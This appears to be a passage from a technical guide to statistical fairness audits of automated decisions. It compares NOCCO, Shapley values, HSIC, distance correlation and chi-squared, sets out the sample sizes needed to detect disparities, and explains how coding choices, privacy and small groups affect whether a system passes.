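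The method still requires ethical judgement. In the Adult data, education and working hours both exceeded the cut-off, but Pelegrina and colleagues set them aside because they saw no fairness concern in splitting people by these features. The algorithm considers only features that someone has already named as candidates. It also labels the highest-scoring category of an attribute as the harmed group, although a squared measure doesn't show whether an association is positive or negative. For race in the Adult data, it labelled white people as the harmed group with one kernel and black people with another.

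The method is more convincing as a way to find attributes that a conventional list leaves out. In the Adult data, the highest score came from splitting people into married and unmarried. The relationship feature also scored high, mainly because the category "husband" reveals that a person is a man. This feature is a proxy, a variable that carries information about a protected attribute, so a developer who deletes the sex column but keeps this one leaves information about sex in the data. An auditor can first set the list on legal and ethical grounds, then use NOCCO only to add to it.

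### Shapley values and proxies

Pelegrina, Couceiro and Duarte extended their method in a 2024 conference paper, *A preprocessing Shapley value-based approach to detect relevant and disparity prone features*. They call high-scoring features "disparity prone" and leave it to practitioners and domain experts to decide whether those features are sensitive, a more cautious approach than the automatic rule in the first paper.

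The new version computes NOCCO for every combination of features. A feature's Shapley value is the average increase in NOCCO when that feature is added to a combination of the others. The Shapley values add up to the NOCCO score of the whole data set. An interaction index shows whether two features together score higher or lower than the sum of their separate scores.

In the COMPAS data, race alone scores 0.0812 and the number of prior offences scores 0.1706. If they carried separate information, the pair would score about 0.2518, but it scores 0.2079. About half of race's score therefore overlaps with that of prior offences. African Americans have 4.24 priors on average, compared with 2.29 for Caucasians. A model that excludes race but uses prior offences could therefore still produce different results by race.

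Shapley values are less suitable for deciding whether to test an attribute, because they split credit between similar features. In a simulation with 3,000 records, Pelegrina and colleagues included two identical features, and each received the same Shapley value, well below its separate NOCCO score. This is sensible for feature importance, since the pair contains no more information than either feature alone. In an audit, however, a protected attribute with a close proxy in the file can appear about half as important as it would without the proxy. NOCCO avoids this problem when it is computed for each attribute separately.

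The evidence that Shapley values predict disparities is also limited. Their rank correlation with differences in accuracy was close to 1 in the COMPAS data, but this covers only three attributes (sex, race and age), and a random ordering of three attributes would match perfectly one time in six. The Adult result, a correlation of 0.94 across six attributes, is somewhat stronger evidence.

### Numbers for categories that have no order

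Race has no natural order, but data files often store it as 1, 2, 3 and so on. A program that treats these codes as quantities will place groups 1 and 3 twice as far apart as groups 1 and 2.

Kim, Moon and Jung (2026), in *An association measure for mixed-type variables*, show how much the numbering of categories can affect Chatterjee's coefficient, a rank-based measure of dependence. They simulated 100 records with six categories and tried all 720 ways to number the categories. The coefficient ranged from about 0.05 to 0.31, and with the default numbering the test missed a real dependence.

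Distance correlation has the same weakness. Suppose 900 people belong to three groups of 300, and a system selects 40% of one group and 50% of each of the other two. For each group, let δ be its share of all the people multiplied by the difference between its selection rate and the overall rate. With codes 1, 2 and 3, the squared distance covariance is

dCov² = 4(δ₁² + δ₃²)

The formula omits the middle group's own departure, so the statistic is 2.5 times as large when the group with the lower rate has code 1 or 3 as when it has code 2. The range of shuffled values is the same in both cases because the groups are equally large. The p-value is therefore about 0.01 with code 1 or 3 and 0.14 with code 2. A company that chooses the codes could turn a failure into a pass without changing any decisions.

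One-hot coding solves this by giving each category its own column of zeros and ones, so that any two people from different groups are equally far apart. HSIC can achieve the same with same/different coding, a kernel that equals 1 for two people in the same group and 0 otherwise. In the example, the p-value is about 0.02 however the auditor numbers the groups. Kim and colleagues simulated 200 records with six equally likely categories and a numerical variable, and found that distance covariance with one-hot coding had 92% power and HSIC with same/different coding had 91%.

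Numeric codes are appropriate when the categories have a meaningful order, as levels of education do. The auditor still has to decide how far apart to place the levels.

### Weight given to small groups

Same/different coding treats all pairs of groups alike, but it does not give all groups the same influence on the result. With three or more groups of unequal size, HSIC gives much less weight to small groups than the chi-squared test does.

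Edelmann and Goeman derive HSIC with same/different coding from the table of counts. It takes the difference between the actual count in each cell and the count expected under independence, squares it, and adds up the results. Chi-squared also divides each squared difference by the expected count. For a yes/no decision, let p_g be the share of people in group g, r_g the group's selection rate and q the overall rate. In the "yes" cell, group g departs from its expected share of the total by p_g(r_g − q), and in the "no" cell by the same amount with the opposite sign. This gives

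HSIC = 2 Σ p_g² (r_g − q)²

χ² = n Σ p_g (r_g − q)² / [q(1 − q)]

HSIC weights each group's squared gap by the square of the group's share, while chi-squared weights it by the share itself. The two tests are equivalent if all groups are the same size.

Suppose three groups make up 60%, 38% and 2% of applicants, and the system selects 50% of two groups and 40% of the third. If the disadvantaged group is the one with 2% instead of the one with 38%, the chi-squared signal is about 12 times smaller and the HSIC signal about 180 times smaller. Large-sample theory gives the power of each test at the 0.05 level:

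| Group with the 40% selection rate | Decisions | Power of chi-squared | Power of HSIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38% of applicants | 1,000 | 79% | 86% |
| 2% of applicants | 1,000 | 11% | 5% |
| 2% of applicants | 10,000 | 71% | 7% |

HSIC is the better test when the disparity affects a large group, but it does little better than chance when the disparity affects the small group, even with 10,000 decisions, 200 of them about members of that group. A permutation test gives a valid p-value but does not solve this problem, because the HSIC values from shuffled data vary mainly with chance differences between the two large groups, and this variation hides the small group's gap.

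Scores have the same problem. Edelmann and Goeman show that when the attribute is coded as same/different, HSIC is a sum over groups. Each group contributes the squared distance between its score distribution and everyone else's, multiplied by p_g²(1 − p_g)². For the same difference in scores, the 38% group contributes about 144 times as much as the 2% group.

They defend this weighting by arguing that a test is more likely to detect an association in large categories, and they regard HSIC as a serious competitor to chi-squared. The weighting is reasonable for a researcher who wants to find as many associations as possible, but an auditor often has a particular duty to small minorities. A test that gives those groups almost no weight is a poor basis for a certificate covering everyone.

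Some evidence also favours distance covariance over chi-squared in large sparse tables, where most cells contain few records or none. In *On the properties of distance covariance for categorical data*, Zhang (2024) simulated data with 10,000 features, some of them related to the outcome, and used each statistic to rank the features by strength of dependence. When the feature and the outcome each had eight categories and there were only 25 records, distance covariance ranked a related feature above an unrelated one 78% of the time, compared with 66% for chi-squared. Its advantage shrank as the samples grew.

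Chi-squared is erratic in such tables because it divides by expected counts that can be close to zero. Zhang proves that a small contamination of the data can change the squared distance covariance only by a limited amount, but can change chi-squared without limit. Because distance covariance does not divide by expected counts, a small group cannot have much effect on it, even when the disparity is real. The simulations do not show this drawback because no category in the tables with eight rows and columns had a share below 7%.

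The two findings apply to different audits. Distance covariance suits a file of 200 people with 20 countries of birth and six possible ratings, which resembles Zhang's tables. A file with thousands of yes/no decisions and a few groups of very different sizes calls for chi-squared, with permutation if some expected counts are low. The auditor can also plan to compare each small group separately with everyone else. In the last row of the table, that comparison alone would have 80% power.

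Kim and colleagues' coefficient measures how well a numerical variable predicts a category. They chose a version without extra weights for common categories because the weighted one nearly ignored rare categories. But for a yes/no decision, the numerator of their unweighted version is HSIC multiplied by a constant, so it still weights each group's gap in selection rate by the square of that group's share.

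### Merged categories

Analysts often merge small groups before they compute anything. Pelegrina and colleagues reduced race in the COMPAS data to Caucasian, African-American and other, and country of origin in the Adult data to US and non-US.

Merging groups can strengthen or hide a disparity. If two groups with 2% of applicants each have the same low selection rate, merging them roughly doubles their contribution to HSIC, because each group's weight depends on the square of its share. If the overall selection rate is 50% and the system selects 40% of one group and 60% of the other, the merged group shows no gap. An auditor who merges after seeing the rates could produce either result. It is safer to fix the categories in advance and also publish the separate rates, even for groups too small to test on their own.

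### Age in years or in bands

Distance correlation and HSIC can use age in years, but many audits divide it into bands. Splitting at age 40 hid the hypothetical lender's pattern entirely, and banding also reduces the tests' power to detect a simple trend.

Suppose 1,000 applicants are spread evenly between the ages of 20 and 60, and the selection rate falls steadily from 58% at 20 to 42% at 60. A distance correlation test using age in years has about 82% power. Splitting the applicants at age 40 reduces the power to 72%. Four ten-year bands preserve more information about age, but a chi-squared test on them has only 65% power, because it ignores the order of the bands and so spreads its sensitivity over many patterns other than a steady decline.

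If a system applies an age threshold of 40, splitting age at exactly 40 gives the most powerful test. If a legal rule defines protection by an age limit, the auditor should test that limit as well as age in years.

Using bands to make a system fairer can also leave some dependence on the protected attribute. In *Fair Representation Learning for Continuous Sensitive Attributes*, Kong, Kim and Kim (2025) trained models on the Adult data with methods that reduce the difference between two age bands. Dependence on age in years fell at first and then stopped falling, however strongly the methods enforced equality between the bands. A company could therefore pass an audit that used the same two bands while its decisions still varied with age within each band.

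Using more bands does not reliably solve this problem. In another experiment, Kong and colleagues simulated data sets of 100 records with a known amount of dependence and estimated it using two, three or four bands. The bias grew with the number of bands. An estimator that used no bands, and instead gave more weight to records with similar values of the attribute, was more accurate. Their measure of dependence differs from distance correlation, so these results do not apply to it directly, but bands with few records produce noisy estimates with any measure.

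### Missing and inferred attributes

Some applicants do not state their race or other protected attributes. If the people who withhold them are a random sample of each group, the auditor only loses records. It is more serious if withholding is related to the decision. In the running example, the system rejected 275 of the 500 people in the second group. If 40 of those rejected do not state their group and the auditor drops their records, the group's selection rate rises from 45% to 49%, and the gap shrinks from 5 points to about 1. Keeping "not stated" as a third category would reveal the problem, because nobody in it received a favourable decision.

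Many companies never collect race at all, and an auditor may have to infer it, for example from surnames and addresses. Suppose a fraction a of the people labelled as the first group truly belong to it, and a fraction b of those labelled as the second group belong to that one. If the errors are unrelated to the decisions within each true group, then

observed gap = (a + b − 1) × true gap

If 90% of the group labels are correct in both groups, a 5-point gap appears as 4 points. The signal in distance correlation and HSIC depends on the square of the gap, so it falls to 64% of its true size, and the auditor needs about 1.6 times as many decisions for the same power. If 80% are correct, the auditor needs 2.8 times as many.

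Errors in assigning people to groups weaken the test most when the group is small. Suppose a group makes up 2% of applicants, and a method correctly classifies 95% of its members and 95% of everyone else. The method assigns about 7% of applicants to the group, but only 28% of those belong to it. A true gap of 10 percentage points then appears as 2.8 points, and the test needs four times as many decisions to have the same power as it would with accurate labels.

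Errors of this kind do not create false alarms, because they multiply the true gap by a factor, and a gap of zero stays zero. They make systems more likely to pass, including those whose disparity exceeds the tolerance. If the auditor knows the error rates from a smaller sample with reliable labels, dividing the observed gap by a + b − 1 corrects the estimate. This does not restore the lost power, because the division also increases the uncertainty.

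The formula fails when the errors are related to the decisions. Suppose a lender's system penalises certain postcodes, and the auditor infers race from the same postcodes. People who live there tend to receive both the minority label and a low score, whatever their race. The audit can then overstate the gap between the true groups, or report one that does not exist.

### Tests that keep the attribute private

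Sometimes the holder of the protected attribute cannot share it. For example, a public agency might hold records of race while a company holds the decisions. A trusted third party could combine the two and report only the test result, but even that can reveal something about an individual.

Differential privacy limits this risk. It requires that changing one person's record alters the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε, where a smaller ε means stronger privacy. A looser version allows a small additional difference. Kim and Schrab (2023) developed a differentially private HSIC test in *Differentially Private Permutation Tests*. Their test publishes only whether it rejects independence, so the random noise added for privacy does not have to grow with the number of shuffles. The simplest approach, adding enough noise to publish the original statistic and every shuffled one,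 would require more noise for each additional shuffle.

The test keeps its false-alarm rate at the chosen level in samples of any size, but privacy can reduce its power. Kim and Schrab prove that above a certain value of ε, privacy does not change how fast the smallest detectable dependence shrinks as the sample grows. Below that value, any private test must lose some power. They also find that the bias-corrected form of HSIC needs more noise than the basic form, so it is a poor choice for a private test, even though it suits reporting the strength of dependence.

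The size of the noise depends on how much one record can change the statistic. For two variables with similarities between 0 and 1, *Differentially Private Joint Independence Test* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) bounds the change in the square root of HSIC at 4/n. The average size of the noise is then 8/(nε). In the running example, the square root of HSIC with same/different coding is 0.025. For 1,000 decisions and ε = 1, the average noise is 0.008, about a third of that value. For ε = 0.1 it is 0.08, more than three times the value, and a pass would be almost uninformative about the system. Increasing the number of decisions to 10,000 makes the noise ten times smaller without changing the signal.

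If people do not trust the third party either, they can randomise their own answers before handing them over. For two equal groups and ε = 1, each person would report their true group with 73% probability and the other group otherwise. These are labelling errors with a known rate, so the formula for inferred attributes applies. The measured gap shrinks to 46% of its true size, so the auditor needs about 4.7 times as many decisions.

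An audit report should state the privacy parameter ε next to the p-value, because if a company insists on very strong privacy for a small dataset, its system will probably pass the test even if its decisions depend on the protected attribute.

### Testing several attributes

An audit usually covers more than one attribute. If an auditor runs independent tests on six attributes at the 0.05 level and the decisions depend on none of them, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 26%. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so a p-value must be at or below 0.0083 to be significant. Holm's method applies this limit only to the smallest p-value, then 0.05/5 to the next and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its limit. It gives the same protection against false alarms and rejects at least as many hypotheses as Bonferroni.

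Both corrections reduce power. If a single test has an 80% chance of detecting a disparity, the Bonferroni correction for six tests lowers that chance to 56%. A company could exploit this by asking the auditor to add attributes unlikely to show a disparity. The list of attributes should therefore be short and fixed in advance, and the report should include the uncorrected p-values. In early screening, the auditor may decide not to correct at all.

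Multiple testing is also a problem within a single attribute. Taking the highest score among the categories of race, as Pelegrina and colleagues do, amounts to running several tests and reporting the strongest result. The auditor can correct for this with a permutation test that repeatedly shuffles the decisions, recomputes the score for every category and compares the observed maximum with the maxima from the shuffled data. The same procedure works across attributes if the scores are on a common scale. It is often less strict than a Bonferroni correction because it accounts for how the attributes are related.

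A single test of the decision against all attributes together needs no correction for multiple testing. Distance correlation and HSIC allow this because they can measure distances or similarities between people on several attributes at once. Rejecting independence does not identify the attribute responsible, and attributes unrelated to the decisions add noise that can hide a disparity in one of the others. A later section covers the further difficulties raised by combinations of attributes, such as sex and age together.

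The test by Liu and colleagues has a similar name but a different null hypothesis, that all the variables are independent of one another. They argue that one joint test is better for this purpose than a series of pairwise tests, which would need a correction for multiple testing and would have to split the privacy budget. That is the wrong hypothesis for an audit. If the women among a lender's applicants are younger on average than the men, sex and age are dependent, and with enough data the test will reject even when the lender decides every application by tossing a coin.

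## How small a disparity the tests can detect

In the running example, a test on the 1,000 decisions has about a 35% chance of detecting the 5-point disparity, so roughly two out of three such audits would pass the system. An auditor can calculate this chance before collecting any data, from the group sizes, their selection rates and the number of decisions. For two groups and a yes/no decision, the chance is the same with distance correlation, HSIC and chi-squared, because the three tests are equivalent.

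### From the phi coefficient to a sample size

The square root of the chi-squared statistic, with a minus sign if the gap runs the other way, equals √n times the sample phi coefficient, where n is the number of decisions. Over many samples from the same system, it follows a normal (bell-shaped) curve centred on √n × φ, where φ is the true phi, with a standard deviation of about 1.

Under independence the centre is zero, and 5% of the curve lies beyond 1.96 in one direction or the other, so the test rejects beyond those points. A real disparity shifts the curve sideways. For 80% power, 80% of the shifted curve must lie beyond 1.96. A normal curve has 80% of its area above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its centre, so the centre must be at 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80. Setting √n × φ equal to 2.80 and squaring gives

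n ≈ 7.85 / φ²

To use this, the auditor has to express phi in terms of the gap. If one group has a share p of the people and the selection rates differ by d, the departure from independence δ is p(1 − p)d. With q as the overall selection rate, the formula for phi becomes

φ² = p(1 − p)d² / [q(1 − q)]

and the sample size is

n ≈ 7.85 × q(1 − q) / [p(1 − p)d²]

In the running example, φ² is 0.0025, so 80% power takes about 3,100 decisions. With 1,000 decisions, the curve is centred at 1.58 and only 35% of it lies beyond the cut-off of 1.96, so power is 35%. Power rises to 61% with 2,000 decisions and 94% with 5,000.

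The table gives the number of decisions needed for 80% power at the 5% significance level when the system selects 50% of the larger group and a lower percentage of the smaller one.

| Gap | Equal groups | 10% minority | 2% minority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 19,600 | 54,500 | 250,000 |
| 5 points | 3,100 | 8,700 | 40,000 |
| 10 points | 780 | 2,200 | 10,000 |
| 20 points | 190 | 540 | 2,500 |

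Halving the gap quadruples the number of decisions needed, because the formula divides by d². For a 5-point gap, an audit needs 40,000 decisions if the minority is 2% of the file and 8,700 if it is 10%, but the number of decisions about the minority is similar, at 800 and 870. There are so many decisions about the majority in these cases that its selection rate is known almost exactly, and nearly all the uncertainty comes from the minority. An auditor given a file of 40,000 records should therefore ask how many of them concern the smallest group.

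A given ratio between two groups' selection rates is harder to detect when the rates are low. If a system selects 50% of one group and 40% of another equally large one, the ratio is 0.8 and the audit needs 780 decisions. With the same ratio at rates of 10% and 8%, it needs 6,400. An audit of an employer that hires about one applicant in fifty, with rates of 2% and 1.6%, needs about 35,000.

The number 7.85 depends on the chosen error rates. If an auditor wants only one in twenty systems with the stated gap to pass, instead of one in five, the number becomes 13.0, and the required sample size for the 5-point gap rises from 3,100 to about 5,200. With 80% power and a Bonferroni correction for six attributes, the number is 12.1. Labelling errors and repeated applicants, covered in earlier sections, increase the required sample size further.

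### Choosing whom to sample

The table assumes that the groups appear in the sample in their natural proportions. An auditor who can choose whom to sample needs far fewer records. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, give a formula that allows for this choice:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [σ₁²/p₁ + σ₂²/(1 − p₁)] / (τ − U)²

Here p₁ is the fraction of the sample the auditor takes from the first group, τ is the disparity to detect, and U is the tolerance, which may be zero. The terms σ₁² and σ₂² are the variances of individual outcomes within each group. For a selection rate M, the variance is M(1 − M). With equal groups, a 5-point disparity and zero tolerance, the formula again gives a sample size of about 3,100.

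The total sample is smallest when the auditor divides it between the groups in proportion to their standard deviations, σ₁ and σ₂, which survey statisticians call Neyman allocation. Selection rates of 50% and 45% have almost the same standard deviation, so the best split is nearly half and half, however small the minority is in the population. When one group's rate is close to 0% or 100%, its outcomes vary less, so the auditor can sample fewer people from it.

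Singh and colleagues illustrate the formula with a model that uses US census survey data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. It predicts a high income for 44% of white people and 35% of Black people, who make up about 7% of the data. With the best split between the two groups, 855 records are enough to detect this gap with 80% power. If the auditor sampled people at random, they would need about 3,400.

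An auditor can oversample the minority only if they can run the model on new cases or draw from a large pool of past decisions. If they receive a finished file with 200 minority applicants, adding more majority applicants soon stops increasing the test's power. Even with unlimited majority applicants, those 200 give 80% power only for a gap of about 10 percentage points or more.

The formula also covers other fairness measures. The true positive rate is the share of people with the outcome of interest, such as a high income, whom the model correctly identifies. In the census example, auditing the gap in true positive rates took 1,379 records, about 1.6 times as many as auditing demographic parity. The ratio would have been more than two if the gaps had been equal, but the gap in true positive rates was larger, at 11 points instead of 9, which made it easier to detect. True positive rates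 take more records to audit mainly because only people with the outcome count towards them. If 30% of people have it, the auditor must collect more than three records for each one that counts.

In the example, Singh and colleagues set τ to the gap they had already estimated from the test data. This is convenient for an illustration but unsuitable for an audit that may lead to a certificate, because a small pilot study can overestimate the gap by chance and so make the main sample too small. The auditor should set τ to the smallest gap the audit must not miss, whatever the pilot's estimate.

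### Groups too small for any finding

Below a certain size, a group cannot produce a significant result. In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025), Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues calculated these limits for groups within a large population. If a system refuses half of all applicants, a group of 10 needs at least 9 refusals for a significant result at the 5% level. The group's true refusal rate would have to be about 92% for the test to have 80% power.

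The limit is stricter when favourable decisions are rare. If a system refuses 90% of people overall, a group needs at least 35 members, all refused, to show a significant disadvantage. The probability that all 35 would be refused by chance is 0.9³⁵, or 2.5%, which is the threshold for each direction in a two-sided test at the 5% level. A system that refused everyone in a group of 30 would therefore always pass.

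For small groups, Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues recommend a Bayesian method that combines the counts with a prior distribution and reports a range of plausible gaps. This interval is more trustworthy than one from the normal approximation, but it is still very wide for a group of 10 because the data contain so little information.

The formula for n applies only to comparisons of rates and to tests equivalent to them. *FairTree* (2026) simulated 500 records with a fixed difference between two groups in the size of a model's errors. A fluctuation test kept high power when the minority made up only 20% of the sample, while a permutation test had low power at every minority share. An auditor who uses a less familiar statistic should therefore simulate its power instead of inferring it from the number of records.

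### Small samples from large systems

A system that makes millions of decisions may still yield small audit samples. Suppose a vendor's hiring system assesses a million applicants a year for 200 employers, an average of 5,000 each. If an average employer's applicants are spread evenly over five kinds of job, each kind gets 1,000 a year, or 250 a quarter. A group that makes up 10% of applicants then accounts for 25 of the 250. If the majority group's selection rate is 50%, a test on that quarter's decisions has 80% power only when the two groups' selection rates differ by about 29 percentage points or more.

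An auditor often has good reasons to look at such a slice, because employers may set their own cut-offs, different jobs attract different applicants, and developers retrain systems during the year. Combining the slices, while shuffling decisions only within each one, recovers much of the power if the disparity is similar in all of them. But the combined result describes the vendor's customers on average, so a serious disparity at one employer can go undetected among the other 199.

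The next table shows the smallest gap, in percentage points, that the test detects with 80% power when the system selects 50% of the larger group.

| Decisions | Equal groups | 10% minority | 2% minority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8.8 | 14.8 | 31.6 |
| 10,000 | 2.8 | 4.7 | 10.0 |
| 100,000 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

Published audits have the same problem. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) examined how reproducible fairness audits are. In its diabetes data, the comparison of true positive rates by race uses 43 hospital readmissions in one group and 31 in the other, from only 38 and 24 patients. Even if every readmission were a separate patient, the smallest detectable gap would be about 32 percentage points when the better-served group has a true positive rate of 50%.

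The same work tested whether audit verdicts changed when identical models ran under different numerical settings, such as the precision of the arithmetic. For one set of verdicts, the limit on disparity was 0.05. Of the 17 verdicts whose 95% interval contained the limit, 6 changed under at least one setting, while none of the other 43 did. When a sample is too small to show clearly which side of the limit the disparity is on, a numerical setting unrelated to fairness can determine whether the system passes.

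Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) show in *KAISEN* how small subgroups can become when an audit of a large dataset covers many groups. They simulated 12,000 patients for each of 16 diseases and audited a prediction model across 15 attributes and three combinations of attributes. The median subgroup in the test data had 308 patients, and the smallest, Black patients without insurance, had 30. Error rates differed between age groups by 11 percentage points on average, but the difference was not significant for any of the 16 diseases. They calculated that the smallest detectable gap for age was 33 points, so the non-significant results could reflect either no disparity or too little power to detect one.

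They recommend reporting this detectable gap next to every result, but in their own results it is only a rough guide. The gap between patients with and without disabilities averaged 9.5 points, well below the calculated limit of 17, yet it was significant for all 16 diseases. One likely reason is that the significance tests pooled three simulated cohorts, while the calculation used the number of patients in one. An auditor should calculate the detectable gap for the same records and test used in the audit.

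### The square-root rate for scores

For yes/no decisions, the smallest gap the tests can detect shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of decisions, because chance variation in the observed gap shrinks at the same rate. With two equally sized groups and a selection rate of 50%, the observed gap has a standard error of 1/√n, which is 3.2 percentage points for 1,000 decisions. A true gap much smaller than that is hard to distinguish from chance.

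Scores do not have a single gap, so theorists measure the departure from independence by the square root of HSIC. For two groups and a yes/no decision, this is proportional to the gap. Kim and Schrab established that the smallest dependence the permutation test reliably detects also shrinks as 1/√n, and Liu and colleagues extended the result to any number of variables. Their bound is a constant multiplied by

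√( max{log(1/α), log(1/β)} / n )

where α is the significance level and β is the acceptable chance of a miss. The bound holds for every kind of dependence whose square-root HSIC is at least that large, whatever its shape.

They also prove that, for common kernels such as the Gaussian and for small error rates, every test with a false alarm rate of at most α will too often miss some dependence of order 1/√n. A different statistic can therefore improve the constant or detect particular patterns better, but no valid test can improve on the 1/√n rate for all patterns at once. Zhang and Zhu (2023), in *A fast and accurate kernel-based independence test*, found the same kind of rate for a version of HSIC that replaces permutation with an approximation. The block-swapping method of Domingo-Enrich and colleagues also achieves it.

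These theorems describe how the detectable dependence changes with sample size, but they do not give an auditor a practical number of records to collect. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues state their bound with explicit constants, so it can be checked. In the running example, the square root of HSIC with same/different coding is 0.025. Their theorem guarantees 80% power against a dependence of that size only with about a billion decisions, whereas the direct calculation gives 3,100. The theorem's figure is so much larger because it covers every distribution and every bounded kernel, and the proof takes a cautious bound at each step. The formula for rates, or a simulation using scores that resemble the real ones, is better for planning an audit.

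Rindt, Sejdinovic and Steinsaltz (2020), in *Consistency of permutation tests for HSIC and dHSIC*, proved that the power of the permutation test approaches 100% against any fixed dependence as the sample grows. This property, called consistency, makes HSIC an omnibus test. But it does not determine how fast the power rises, and at every sample size some disparities are too small for the test to detect.

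Scores can nevertheless reduce the number of people an audit needs. Suppose the scores in two equal groups follow normal curves of the same width, and a cut-off selects 50% of one group and 45% of the other. The average scores then differ by about 0.13 standard deviations. Comparing the averages detects this difference with 80% power from about 2,000 people. Using only the decisions takes about 3,100, because a yes/no decision doesn't show how far each person was from the cut-off. Distance correlation and HSIC need somewhat more than 2,000 people when applied to the scores, because they are also sensitive to other patterns. An auditor with a limited number of records should therefore ask the company for the scores as well as the decisions. The scores help only if the disparity arises in them and not in a later step, such as a manager's choice among the people above the cut-off.

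### Early experiments with small samples

In some early papers on HSIC, the test succeeded with a few dozen records. Ramdas and Wehbe (2015), in *Nonparametric Independence Testing for Small Sample Sizes*, simulated pairs of variables with nonlinear relationships that ordinary correlation misses. They used a Gaussian kernel and ran 200 trials per setting, shuffling the data 2,000 times in each. The power of ordinary HSIC at the 5% level rose from 52% to 91% in one data set as the sample grew, and ranged from 18% to 91% across the settings of another. It never exceeded 34% for points scattered around a ring.

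They also tested shrinkage, which pulls the estimated dependence towards zero and sets the smallest values to almost exactly zero. Shrinkage reduces the values from shuffled data more than the value from the original data, so the original stands out more. In the first data set, their more flexible version raised the power from 52% to 71% in the smallest sample but lowered it from 91% to 89% in the largest. On real data, it helped considerably with 35 measurements of light passing through a material and made no difference with 709 aircraft records.

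The relationships in such experiments are usually much stronger than a disparity in selection rates, so these results do not show that a few dozen decisions are enough for a fairness audit. For the hypothetical lender, age determines the score exactly, and the squared distance correlation is 0.28. With 20 applicants spread over the four age bands, the chi-squared formula gives a p-value of about 0.01. In the running example, the squared distance correlation is 0.0025, more than a hundred times smaller. Shrinkage can improve the power for a given sample, but none of the gains that Ramdas and Wehbe report is nearly large enough to make up for that difference.

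### Trivial gaps in very large samples

With millions of records, by contrast, the test detects gaps too small to matter. In a million decisions divided equally between two groups, observed selection rates of 50% and 49.7% give a p-value of about 0.003. With ten million, even a gap of 0.1 percentage points is significant. Hardly any real system has exactly equal rates, so almost every system will fail a test of independence if the file is large enough.

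Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues (2026), in *Measures of classification bias derived from sample size analysis*, use this dependence on sample size to measure bias. They calculate how many records a test would need to detect the difference between two groups' error rates, and treat a system as less biased if the number is larger. For one face-recognition model, the true positive rates for Indian women and men were 96.00% and 96.11%, and detecting the difference would require a sample of 536,364. The required sample size conveys the smallness of the gap better than a p-value does.

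However, the measure can rank systems differently from the size of the gap. For Asian faces, one model recognised 65% of women and 80% of men, and another recognised 82% and 94%. The second model has the smaller gap, 13 points instead of 15, but detecting it takes only 101 records, compared with 154 for the first, because rates close to 100% vary less by chance. The second model is therefore more biased by this measure. That ranking may be defensible if the ratio of error rates matters most, but an auditor whose tolerance is in percentage points should not judge the size of a gap by how easily it is detected.

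When a certificate depends only on statistical significance, a company with a small gap and many records can be more likely to fail than one with a large gap and few records. With equal groups, a company with a million decisions and a true gap of 0.3 percentage points fails the test about 85% of the time, while one with 200 decisions and a true gap of 10 percentage points fails about 30% of the time. A company that controls its own data can also improve its chances of passing by supplying fewer records.

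A tolerance above zero removes the penalty for trivial gaps. In the formula of Singh and colleagues, the auditor then tests whether the gap exceeds the tolerance, U. A company with a gap of 0.3 points and a tolerance of 5 has almost no chance of failing, however large its file. However, detecting real violations requires a larger sample. Detecting a 10-point gap takes about 780 decisions when the tolerance is zero, but about 3,100 when it is 5 points, because the gap is then only 5 points above the tolerance instead of 10. Companies with small samples still pass too easily, since this version requires evidence of a violation before a company fails. A later section covers the sample sizes needed for the reverse arrangement, in which the company must show that its gap is within the tolerance.

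## Disparities these tests detect poorly

The sample sizes in the previous section are for a difference in selection rates between two groups. When an audit involves ages, scores or several attributes at once, two disparities of the same size can take very different numbers of records to detect, because distance correlation and HSIC give some patterns much more weight than others. A different test would only change which patterns get more weight.

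### A promise about unlimited data

A consistent omnibus test will detect any fixed dependence given enough records, but the number needed may depend on the pattern of dependence. An auditor has a fixed number of records and does not know the pattern, and so would like a sample size that gives good power against every dependence of at least a given strength.

For continuous data, no sample size is large enough to guarantee that a test will reliably detect every dependence of a given strength. Zhang (2019), in *BET on Independence*, measured strength by total variation distance, the largest gap between any event's true probability and its probability under independence. It runs from 0 to 1. Zhang proved that for every sample size and every test with a 5% false-alarm rate, there is some dependence of the given strength that the test detects barely more than 5% of the time.

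In Zhang's example, every point in a scatterplot lies on one of the two diagonals of a square, so the points form a cross. The next version divides the square into quarters and puts a cross in each, the one after that has 16 crosses, and so on. The total variation distance from independence is 1 in every version, because independent data would almost never fall exactly on the lines. Yet in simulations with 64 crosses, many tests, including kernel-based ones, had no power even with 20,000 records, although anyone looking at the scatterplot could see the pattern. With n records, Zhang's own test, designed for such patterns, can detect detail down to about log₂ n halvings of the range, so doubling the records adds only one more halving.

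This is consistent with Kim and Schrab's guarantee that the HSIC permutation test detects every dependence above a certain size, because they measure size by HSIC itself. HSIC shrinks as the pattern becomes finer, even if the total variation distance stays at 1.

### The proof by ever finer waves

Berrett, Kontoyiannis and Samworth (2020), in *Optimal rates for independence testing via U-statistic permutation tests*, proved a similar result with a short argument that also shows how the loss of power arises. Suppose a system makes 1,000 yes/no decisions about applicants spread evenly over an age range. Let u run from 0 for the youngest to 1 for the oldest, and let the selection rate follow a wave:

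rate(u) = 50% + 6.3% × cos(πku)

With k = 1, the rate falls from about 56% for the youngest to 44% for the oldest. With k = 2, it falls and then rises again, and larger k adds more turns. An auditor who knew k could test for that wave alone with 80% power, whatever k was.

An auditor who does not know k needs one test for all the waves. The waves are uncorrelated with one another, so a rule for rejecting independence that lines up closely with one of them has less room to line up with the rest. In the proof, the squared alignments add up to at most the significance level α. Among M waves, at least one therefore has a share of α/M or less, and the power against that wave is at most

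α + √( [(1 + ρ²)ⁿ − 1] α / M )

plus an arbitrarily small amount. Here ρ² is the strength of the dependence, measured by the squared difference between the joint density and the density under independence. In the example it is 0.00785 for every k. With 1,000 decisions and 50,000 waves, any test with a 5% false-alarm rate has power of at most about 10% against at least one of them. As M grows, the limit falls towards 5%.

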